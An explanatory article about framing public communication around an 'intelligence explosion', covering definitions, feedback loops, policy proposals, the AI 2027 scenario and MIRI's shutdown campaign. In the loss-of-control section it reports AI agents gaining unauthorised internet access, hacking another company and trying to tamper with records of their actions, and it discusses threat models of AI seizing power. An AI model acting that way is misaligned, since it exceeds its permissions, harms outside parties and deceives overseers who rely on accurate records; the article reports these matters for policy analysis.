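# The "intelligence explosion" as a framing for public communication about AI progress

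## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means to build communication around it

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems build better AI systems, so advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s. It now appears in newspaper headlines, executives' essays and senators' speeches, and some researchers, companies and campaigners build their public communication about AI around it. Others think the idea is mistaken or that dwelling on it does harm.

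Their dispute mixes the question of how likely an explosion is with the question of whether it helps people to hear about AI in these terms. Someone can think an explosion quite likely and still doubt that the phrase is useful to voters, or think it improbable and still want governments to plan for it, as they plan for floods.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965 and published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design them better than any person could. If people could build such a machine, it ought to be able to build something better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably"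 follow and would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each system builds a better one, which is in turn more capable of building the next. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement, and an explosion is only one of its possible outcomes. He uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, where progress speeds up only by a fixed multiple, or where the gains soon die out.

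Given that range of outcomes, "unquestionably" looks too strong. Good's steps support the conclusion that better machines could follow, but they don't establish how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, even a very able machine may take longer and longer to find each one. Good's definition also sets a higher bar than the argument needs. To start the loop, a machine has to match or beat people at AI research, but not at unrelated work such as diplomacy. Most current versions of the argument therefore begin with automating AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning the ideas, code, experiments, training and testing that go into a new system.

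Good's most famous sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, and people often end the quotation there, as *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) does. The full sentence, which Gizmodo reprints, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Campaigners now use Good's argument to urge caution, but he gave it as a reason to hurry, and opened his paper by stating that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

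### How fast counts as an explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. The paper calls on governments to prepare, and its definition now has the widest backing among prominent AI researchers. Fitting two years of advances into two months, for example, would mean progress at twelve times the usual pace. If AI only doubled the pace of its own development, that would be remarkable, but a year's advances would still take six months, well short of what the definition requires.

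Other writers define an intelligence explosion differently, so two people who give different odds for one may be predicting different events. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who write for the research organisation Forethought, set no speed threshold because they consider any particular speed fairly arbitrary. They also don't require continuing acceleration. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster once, and the new pace then held steady, that could qualify. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers used a third definition, a feedback loop that makes *technological* progress more than ten times faster in under five years, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) for the Future of Life Institute. AI progress could speed up that much while progress in medicine, which has to wait for clinical trials, did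 not.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops in which AI systems can contribute to better AI. The loops differ in what the AI improves and in how long each improvement takes to feed back into the next system.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading system; much less for adjustments after training |
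| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring the new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory |

The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably take it over first. The work is entirely digital. AI companies own the workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them, and a program can often check quickly whether a change has helped. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and because hardware experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production also requires capable robots, from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant.

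An intelligence explosion requires a large improvement from each turn of the loop as well as short delays. A loop that turns every three months but yields a one per cent gain each time would not produce one. Much of the debate among specialists is about whether software research can keep supplying large improvements. If it can, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. If it cannot, Davidson and colleagues think that the software and chip-technology loops together, or all three loops combined, might still produce an explosion, though a less sudden one.

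The loops also differ in how visible they would be to the public. Robots would take years to build a wave of chip factories, and people living nearby would notice. A software-driven explosion could begin on existing computers inside a handful of companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. People outside would depend on what those companies chose to disclose or were required to disclose.

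### Neighbouring words

Hastings-Woodhouse's explainer opens by presenting "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for the same thing, machines surpassing human intelligence. Many readers will stop before the later correction, where Hastings-Woodhouse explains that machines could overtake people gradually, one skill after another, whereas "explosion" implies a distinct trigger followed by very rapid growth.

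Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability. AGI is roughly as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks, while superintelligence is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a sharp increase in the speed of AI progress. Thirty years of steady progress could produce superintelligence without an explosion, and an explosion could stall after a few months for lack of computing power, before reaching superintelligence. An explosion could also start before AGI, if AI masters AI research sooner than other work.

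Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is a short one. An intelligence explosion is one way a fast takeoff could happen. "Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it describes a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. Some models of recursive self-improvement contain such a curve, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to follow it all the way; some limit would be reached first. Futurists borrowed the word for any great turning point in technology, often with what Ord calls "an almost mystical undertone". The word adds little except atmosphere to a message for the general public.

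### Four claims that run together

A good deal of confusion comes from treating a chain of separate claims as one:

1. AI does part of AI R&D (partial automation).
2. AI could do all of it (full automation).
3. Full automation would make AI progress accelerate (acceleration).
4. The acceleration would squeeze years of advances into months (compression).

Partial automation, full automation, acceleration and compression each need their own kind of evidence. Company records can establish partial automation. According to company data that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems did with no more than broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Full automation is a forecast about the tasks that AI still fails at, such as research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days but OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot, which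 Chan and colleagues mention. Acceleration depends on whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and colleagues note that even a large initial speed-up could fade. Compression depends on how strong the acceleration is and how long it lasts.

The evidence for partial automation of AI research is good, but it does not establish that progress will be compressed. It would be easy to write, "AI already does a quarter of the research at a leading AI company, so years of progress will soon arrive in months," but that inference leaves out both full automation and acceleration. Suppose that the automated 26% of the work took no time, and that the staff spread themselves over the remaining 74% at their old pace. A year's research would then take roughly nine months. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is still a fair reason to take full automation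 more seriously. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is a serious possibility, write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set one off, though they judge that newer systems are probably getting close.

Professionals make this slip too. Chan and colleagues end their paper by warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Axios headlined its report (Olson, 2026) *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. AI had begun helping to improve AI well before September 2026, so a reader who knew that and saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that the window was already closing.

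### Frames

The political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Communicators can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which a distant civil war was the problem, communist rebels were its cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

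Framing can have a large effect even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by how many people would die, so the certain option meant 400 deaths, and only 22% chose it.

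A message built around an intelligence explosion usually presents speed as the problem and the automation of AI R&D as the cause. The judgment and the remedy vary more. One speaker condemns a reckless race and asks for a halt, another asks for reporting rules, and Good, who had the same mechanism in mind, wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early. Entman argues that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. This frame is likely to leave out things unrelated to speed, such as the faults of systems already in use. A frame in a text is also not guaranteed to affect readers, because what stands out to them depends partly on the ideas they already hold. Testing is needed to find out whether this frame works on a given audience.

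A single term can carry a frame, and once a term is standard, a speaker who uses another risks sounding ignorant or going unheard. A recent change in American government vocabulary is therefore awkward for anyone who talks about these subjects. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one and that the order changes no statute. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a program that suggests films. According to the Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, the government wanted to improve the public's increasingly negative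 view of the technology.

In ordinary technical use, superintelligence still means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes the confusion over the term. The White House has announced a "super intelligence" competition for children, while Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and readers have to work out that the two mean different things. The new usage has not replaced "artificial intelligence" either. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the older term, and when the Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names. For now, anyone who warns an American audience about superintelligence needs to define the term.

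### Working back from the event

Communicators can also plan around an intelligence explosion without ever mentioning it. They treat it as an expected event and work backward to decide what people would need before it happens.

Suppose AI made several years' worth of progress in six months. For each audience, a communicator would ask what those people would have to do during those six months and how long they would need to prepare. Any preparation that takes longer than six months has to be finished before the explosion starts. The answers give a communication goal, which is a statement of what a named audience should know, believe or be able to do by a given time. Nobody can predict when an explosion would start, so the deadline has to be tied to something observable, such as the share of AI R&D that runs without close supervision, or to a date in the audience's own calendar. GovAI's *What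 If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, states part of such a goal. It names an audience, policymakers including heads of government, and two tasks, understanding the possibility and preparing for it, but gives no deadline beyond "urgently".

During those six months, a legislator might have to decide whether a company may continue, based on evidence that only the company holds. Passing a law can easily take longer than that, so she needs a reporting duty already in force, officials who can read the reports, and a legal power to act on them. Chan and colleagues observe that existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for R&D inadequately or do not specify which figures to report. A suitable goal would be for members of her committee to be able to name the figures companies should disclose, and to have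 a draft bill requiring their disclosure, by the end of the current session. She can vote for such a bill even if she thinks an explosion is improbable.

Journalists face a different time constraint. When a company announces that its AI "now improves itself", the story is due within hours, so the reporter must already know how partial automation differs from acceleration, which figures are relevant to each, and whom to call. Entman warns that reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still pass on a single dominant frame, because a few scattered contrary facts do not amount to a rival interpretation. So the goal might be that, before the next major model release, AI reporters can say which of the four claims a company's evidence supports and explain a serious opposing view as fully as the company's own.

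Voters have no access to the companies and little time for the subject. They act mainly through elections, so they need the information before polling day. It would help them to know that AI companies use AI to build AI, that specialists disagree about how much this will speed up progress, and that candidates differ over what to do about it. They don't need to understand the feedback loops. The communication works in practice if voters can ask a candidate about this and recognise an evasive answer. They can do this without knowing the term "intelligence explosion".

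## The case for warning now so that society can prepare

People who want the public and governments warned now argue that an intelligence explosion could begin within a few years, and that laws, treaties and new agencies take about as long to put in place. The argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks that an explosion is a serious possibility and that preparing unnecessarily would do far less harm than being unprepared.

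There may be little time to warn American officials. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems could complete months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. The current president's term ends in January 2029, and the senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. If an explosion began in 2028, many of those handling it in Washington would be people who hold office now or have just won it. Anyone who wants them to understand the possibility beforehand has to reach them during this presidential term.

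### The September 2026 paper as a warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper on September 28, 2026, through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, an Oxford philosopher and an economist who studies AI are also co-authors.

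The warning carries weight partly because of who signed it. Hinton has warned about AI for years, so policymakers would have learned little from his signature alone. Pachocki and Clark hold senior posts at competing companies that are trying to automate AI R&D, and they have seen evidence that outsiders have not. Their position also gives sceptics a reason for suspicion. Hastings-Woodhouse advises readers to treat insiders' predictions with some scepticism, because companies gain from hype about their products, and a warning that a product may transform the world can also advertise it. However, the paper's proposals would bind the signatories' own employers first, because the strictest duties would fall on companies at the frontier of automated research.

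Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper commits neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to anything. Stan also reported that Dawn Song, whose only affiliation in the author list is the University of California, Berkeley, is Meta's vice president of AI research.

Chan and colleagues address policymakers, up to heads of government, and word the facts cautiously, even phrasing their title as a question. They write that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible, but they call that evidence mixed and in places indirect, describe four frictions that could slow or prevent an explosion, and give no probability for one. Clark (2026) had been bolder on his own in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter. He gave a 60% or higher chance that AI R&D without any human involvement would arrive by the end of 2028,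 and added that he was not sure society was ready. That forecast concerns full automation rather than an explosion, so it doesn't contradict the joint paper. But the paper's 22 signatories probably had to use wording that the most cautious of them could accept.

The recommendations are much firmer than the findings. The authors say policymakers should act "urgently", but concede much uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The two positions are consistent if the stakes are high enough and waiting for certainty would use up the time available, but that reasoning is hard to convey in a short news item. Olson first reported the authors as saying that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, and explained only further down that they consider it far from certain.

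One of the three dangers the paper describes is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, especially where threats spread more easily than defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

Another danger is loss of control. As people withdraw from AI research, they lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, and a badly behaved system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues write, loss of control could end in human extinction. They point to an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging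 Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that developers can fail to contain today's systems, but Chan and colleagues rely on argument for the further claim that an explosion could make such failures catastrophic.

The third danger is that an intelligence explosion could destroy the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. Those checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A company with secret access to a far better AI system could use it to persuade key officials, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to stay in power.

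All these effects could turn out milder. Chan and colleagues note that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so generally. Experiments and supply chains could also hold back new technology, and AI might speed up safety research.

Their requests to policymakers also come in three groups:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how R&D spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Governments could also place auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators do with power plants.
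- **Ways to steer and constrain.** Governments would set safety conditions for continued development, prepare to pause particular research work in data centres, and develop methods of verifying international agreements. Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.
- **Preparation to adapt.** Governments would write emergency plans, fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and give citizens and civil society groups the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

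Only the middle group would directly slow AI development, and it consists mostly of options to hold in reserve. A government could adopt the other two groups without restricting how fast the companies work.

### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had made a broader case eighteen months earlier, about progress in technology generally and not only in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

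MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI researchers the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the amount of computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold and the efficiency with which it runs each one grows about tenfold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. While AI contributes little to research, its rapid growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to multiply every year.

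This calculation assumes only that existing trends continue to that point and beyond. AI doesn't have to speed up its own development, although that would bring the change sooner. Much of the warning would therefore still hold if this feedback loop proved weak. It is less certain how much progress the added research effort would produce, because 25 times as much effort will not yield 25 times as many discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains where research depends on lengthy experiments, as in drug development.

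"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this speed by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The example can show a reader who knows nothing about AI why speed might be dangerous even if every invention were welcome, since people would still need as long as ever to think, consult and sleep.

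MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that would force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. These include AI systems seizing power, people using AI to seize power, new weapons of mass destruction, a scramble for resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have if they can suffer. Many people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that needs work now is making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, because a well-behaved superintelligence could then solve the rest.

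Advocates of early warning reply that some problems would arrive before this help did. A small group might take over a country using AI of intermediate ability, and any superintelligence that came later would belong to that group. Some solutions also depend on slow human processes. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and a minister who has never thought about the subject can't absorb the background in an afternoon, however good her AI adviser is.

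MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend raising awareness in advance, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up when they face crucial choices. They worry that if AI progresses through a series of modest advances, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. They propose agreeing beforehand on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

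Figures from Anthropic show that such a trigger depends heavily on what is measured. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but in August they did only 26% of its R&D work with no more than high-level supervision. The 50% trigger was therefore reached months ago by the first measure but has not been reached by the second. Chan and colleagues admit that how to tell when an explosion has begun is still an unsolved problem. Anyone who ties a public warning to a trigger needs to specify the figure, who will publish it, and what should happen when it reaches the agreed level.

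### *AI 2027*, a warning in the form of a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to describe an intelligence explosion to a wide readership. It is a fictional scenario of about 50 pages that follows an American AI company and its Chinese rival, at times month by month. In the story, AI systems fully automate coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a much better "slowdown" ending.

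The scenario was produced by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He and three colleagues wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they described each period as their best guess at what would follow from the last. They insisted that they were not recommending or urging anything, though they also hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading.

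To encourage debate, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to its *About Us* page. The team also built a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people that starts when an American company has a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. They had run it more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. A staffer may well learn more from an afternoon of making decisions under pressure than from a briefing on growth rates.

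Writing a story can expose gaps that are easy to miss in an argument, because the writers have to decide who does what, and when. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many plans for handling AI turn out not to work once someone goes through them step by step. He calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and thinks that people who expect society to muddle through should do it too. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, applies the method to a plan for delaying superintelligence, and he describes it as a recommendation.

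The same detail is a weakness in a public warning. Each added event makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true. Readers may remember a date in the title as a firm prediction, despite any caveats in the text. The authors have since had to explain revisions to their forecasts.

A story about governments and company chiefs also leaves most readers with no part to play. A software developer who said he lived in a third-world country commented on the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, *Our first project*, asking what he could do and whether he should "just lie down and die". One comment isn't evidence of how common that reaction was, but the announcement contained no answer to his question. The AI Futures Project later published a post titled "What you can do about AI 2027".

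### What each audience would need to be able to do

Public awareness of an intelligence explosion is too vague a goal to plan for or check. The proposals of Chan and colleagues and of MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest more specific goals, and planners can ask whether work toward each would be wasted if no explosion came.

| Audience | What they should be able to do | By when | Value if no explosion comes |
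|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Name who decides what if AI progress suddenly jumps, having rehearsed it once | First year in office | High: the same plan serves for a major AI-driven cyberattack |
| Regulators | Obtain and interpret company figures on automated AI R&D | Before an agreed share of that work is automated | High: the figures would also reveal that progress was steady |
| Diplomats and defence officials | Exchange incident reports with rival states and verify a limit on AI development | Before any state thinks it is about to win | Mixed: incident reports stay useful, but verification methods may not |
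| Staff at AI companies | Agree on which projects they would refuse to work on | Before AI can do their jobs | Moderate: some refusals would matter at any speed |
| Civil servants | Use advanced AI safely on sensitive work | Before the next emergency | High: the tools are useful anyway |
| Civil society groups | Detect and challenge unlawful government use of AI | Before governments automate key functions | High: such uses don't depend on an explosion |

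Machine-learning researchers have bargaining power now because their employers need them. Most of it would vanish once AI could do the research, so they have limited time to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union that could refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at more than half, and consider it quite plausible that one will start in the next ten years. They argue that much of the preparation would cost little even if no explosion came, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. As a rough rule, if the chance of an explosion is one in twenty, a measure that helps only in that case is worthwhile if its benefit would then be more than twenty times its cost. Company reporting and emergency rehearsals easily meet this test,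 partly because they have other uses.

The insurance argument is weaker for measures that would constrain AI development. A speed limit on capabilities would delay medical benefits if it took effect unnecessarily. Even an unused power to halt research creates a risk, because a government could abuse it. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely can therefore accept most of the visibility and adaptation measures and still reject a speed limit.

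Planners can make this comparison more systematic by testing each measure against several futures. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, provides five scenarios for this, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A measure that helps in four of the five is easy to defend to a sceptical finance minister, but the case for one that helps only in the explosion depends on that scenario's probability and stakes, and its supporters should say so.

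### Whether warnings encourage a race

A warning could bring about the danger it describes. Anyone who explains why an intelligence explosion matters has to say how much power it might give to whoever controls the resulting AI. A defence minister who hears this may quickly conclude that her country must build it first. The argument that haste could be disastrous for everyone, including the winner, is harder to follow, and she may stop listening before she hears it.

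People who work on AI risk describe this as a contest between a "caution" frame and a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, the main danger is that a hurried race leaves everyone worse off, so countries and companies should build trust, share information and slow down where necessary. In the competition frame, what matters most is who leads, so the right people should move fast and stay ahead. Many people find some truth in both, but the frames often imply opposite actions. The competition frame comes naturally to national security officials, whose job is to worry about rivals.

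The same prediction can be framed as a military advantage or as a threat to stability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, which would probably provide a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues also write that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they present this as a threat to stability and add that rivals might strike first to prevent it. Military leaders could use either passage to argue for a larger budget.

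Some documents also combine calls for preparation with concerns about competition. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, warns that British government is too slow for the changes under way and that without reform the country risks falling behind economically and geopolitically. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse list starting the explosion sooner as one option for making it more manageable, because the change would be spread over a longer period.

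One reply is that the race is already under way. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies openly aim to automate AI R&D, and that they are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Those companies already know what they could gain, so silence would mainly keep legislators and voters from hearing about it. This reply is persuasive for the United States and China, whose leaders have heard the competitive argument many times, but less so for a middle-sized country that has not yet decided whether to join the race.

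A warning can also make clear that winning an AI race might not protect the winner. Of the dangers that Chan and colleagues describe, loss of control shows this best, since an AI system that escapes its developers threatens them along with everyone else. The danger that one state could overpower the others, when presented alone, suggests instead that winning would protect the winner. The order therefore matters when addressing security officials, because a speaker who opens with that danger partly makes the case for racing before reaching the other risks.

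MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a further reply, based on self-interest. They expect a well-managed explosion to create so much wealth that a modest share would satisfy almost anyone. A country should then prefer a guaranteed 20% of it to a 20% chance of all of it. If leaders understood this, they might put more effort into managing the explosion well and less into securing a bigger share. This is a good reason to raise the subject early, because the bargain appeals only while no one knows who will win. A government that rates its own chances at 90% has little reason to settle for 20%. Each side would also have to trust the other to share the wealth after winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

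Chan and colleagues propose that rival states share reports of AI incidents and develop ways to verify agreements, so that a country could slow down without fear of falling behind. They also arranged a Chinese translation of their paper. There are signs that insiders, too, can respond to the prospect of an explosion by seeking restraint. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking that governments have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

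None of this evidence settles how warnings affect the race overall. A petition by employees doesn't show what defence ministries concluded from the same predictions, and the examples on the other side show only that people can use the idea to argue for speed. The objection is strongest against messages that focus only on how enormously powerful AI will be. It is much weaker against a briefing that explains how developers could lose control and proposes something the minister can do with a rival government, such as setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

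## The case for using the warning to slow or stop AI development

Emergency plans and reporting rules help only if people are still in charge when they need them. Some researchers and campaigners think an intelligence explosion would probably end human control. They expect it to produce AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can correct or switch off, so a well-prepared government would fare little better than an unprepared one. If they are right, public communication should build support for preventing an explosion by slowing or stopping AI development.

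Their argument depends more on how likely people are to lose control of AI than on how fast it would progress. A superintelligence that arrived after decades of steady progress could be just as dangerous if nobody had learned to control it. An explosion would add to the danger by leaving much less time to learn how.

### MIRI's campaign for a shutdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, summed up this objective as "Shut it down" in MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy. She wrote that nothing less would stop misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, from destroying humanity. In a footnote, she added that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and that MIRI wants people to build it once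 they know how to do so safely.

The main audience is policymakers and their staff. Many of them can't check MIRI's claims themselves, so Duleba also wanted to reach the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience. She wanted the general public to hear the message because politicians respond to constituents. Technical specialists mattered to her mainly as critics who could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

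Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, and she gave three reasons for refusing. The first was that other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. The second was that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. Her main reason was that she thought only the full message could motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. She feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise unless legislators understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's.

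MIRI also makes a more modest request, for an "off-switch". Governments and companies would set up the controls on computing hardware, international arrangements and procedures needed to halt dangerous AI development quickly if they decided to. This overlaps with the reserve powers that Chan and colleagues ask for, and a politician who is undecided about a shutdown could still support it.

Duleba set no targets for judging whether the campaign was working. She found it hard to measure what op-eds, podcasts and interviews achieved, and asked supporters to report what happened when people came across MIRI's material. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, comes closer to providing a scale. It describes policymakers moving from knowing that serious people are worried, to being convinced, to working for safety, to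 working for it even at some sacrifice to themselves. By the essay's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, which is still far short of voting for a halt. It counted only about three at the last stage.

The essay supports Duleba's claim that few organisations speak candidly. Its author found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About ten civil society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for red lines on AI, but their draft named no specific risk because they feared that officials would dismiss it if it did. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission. This is good evidence that self-censorship happens, but it doesn't show that candour would have persuaded the officials.

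### Why MIRI stopped keeping quiet

For a long time, the prevailing view at MIRI was that people shouldn't talk too much about how powerful AI could become, because others would get excited and build it faster. By 2024, many of its staff thought AI had already attracted so much effort and attention that staying quiet no longer helped.

According to Harlan Stewart, who joined the communications team that year, MIRI had also become increasingly pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI could have carried on quietly if it had expected its technical research to succeed, but getting a treaty requires persuading people.

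The 2024 strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference to accompany it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published the book in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives a condition and an outcome but no date. When OpenAI published a graph of its models' progress in November 2026, Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

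### What a campaign for a halt has to get across

A campaign to halt AI development needs its audience to accept that the danger is grave and that a halt is feasible. Unlike calls for preparation, which depend on deadlines, it doesn't have to persuade people of a particular date or growth curve. The phrase "intelligence explosion" appears nowhere in MIRI's strategy.

Yudkowsky defends this approach by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A chess player facing a top computer program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Critics reply that chess programs have a long record of winning, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. If a theory makes few predictions about the years before the catastrophe, outsiders have little chance to test it in time to act on the result.

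The warning still needs to convey some sense of timing. The head of CeSIA observes that nobody prioritises a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office. The audience has to believe that the danger could arrive soon enough to be their responsibility, but this is a weaker claim than any forecast.

It is harder to convince people that stopping is feasible than that AI is dangerous, because prominent insiders deny that it is feasible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30, 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A listener who believes MIRI about the danger and Amodei about feasibility may despair, or may back whichever company seems most careful. Campaigners can point out that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models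 for a time while it worked on safety and security, and that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These short, voluntary pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks, but stopping every company in the world for decades would be far harder.

Bluntness about catastrophic risk also matters more for slowing or stopping AI than for preparing for it. CeSIA's head thinks it can make sense to hold back about that risk in a first meeting if the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Reporting rules don't, because they have other uses, but hardly anyone would support a worldwide halt for a lesser reason.

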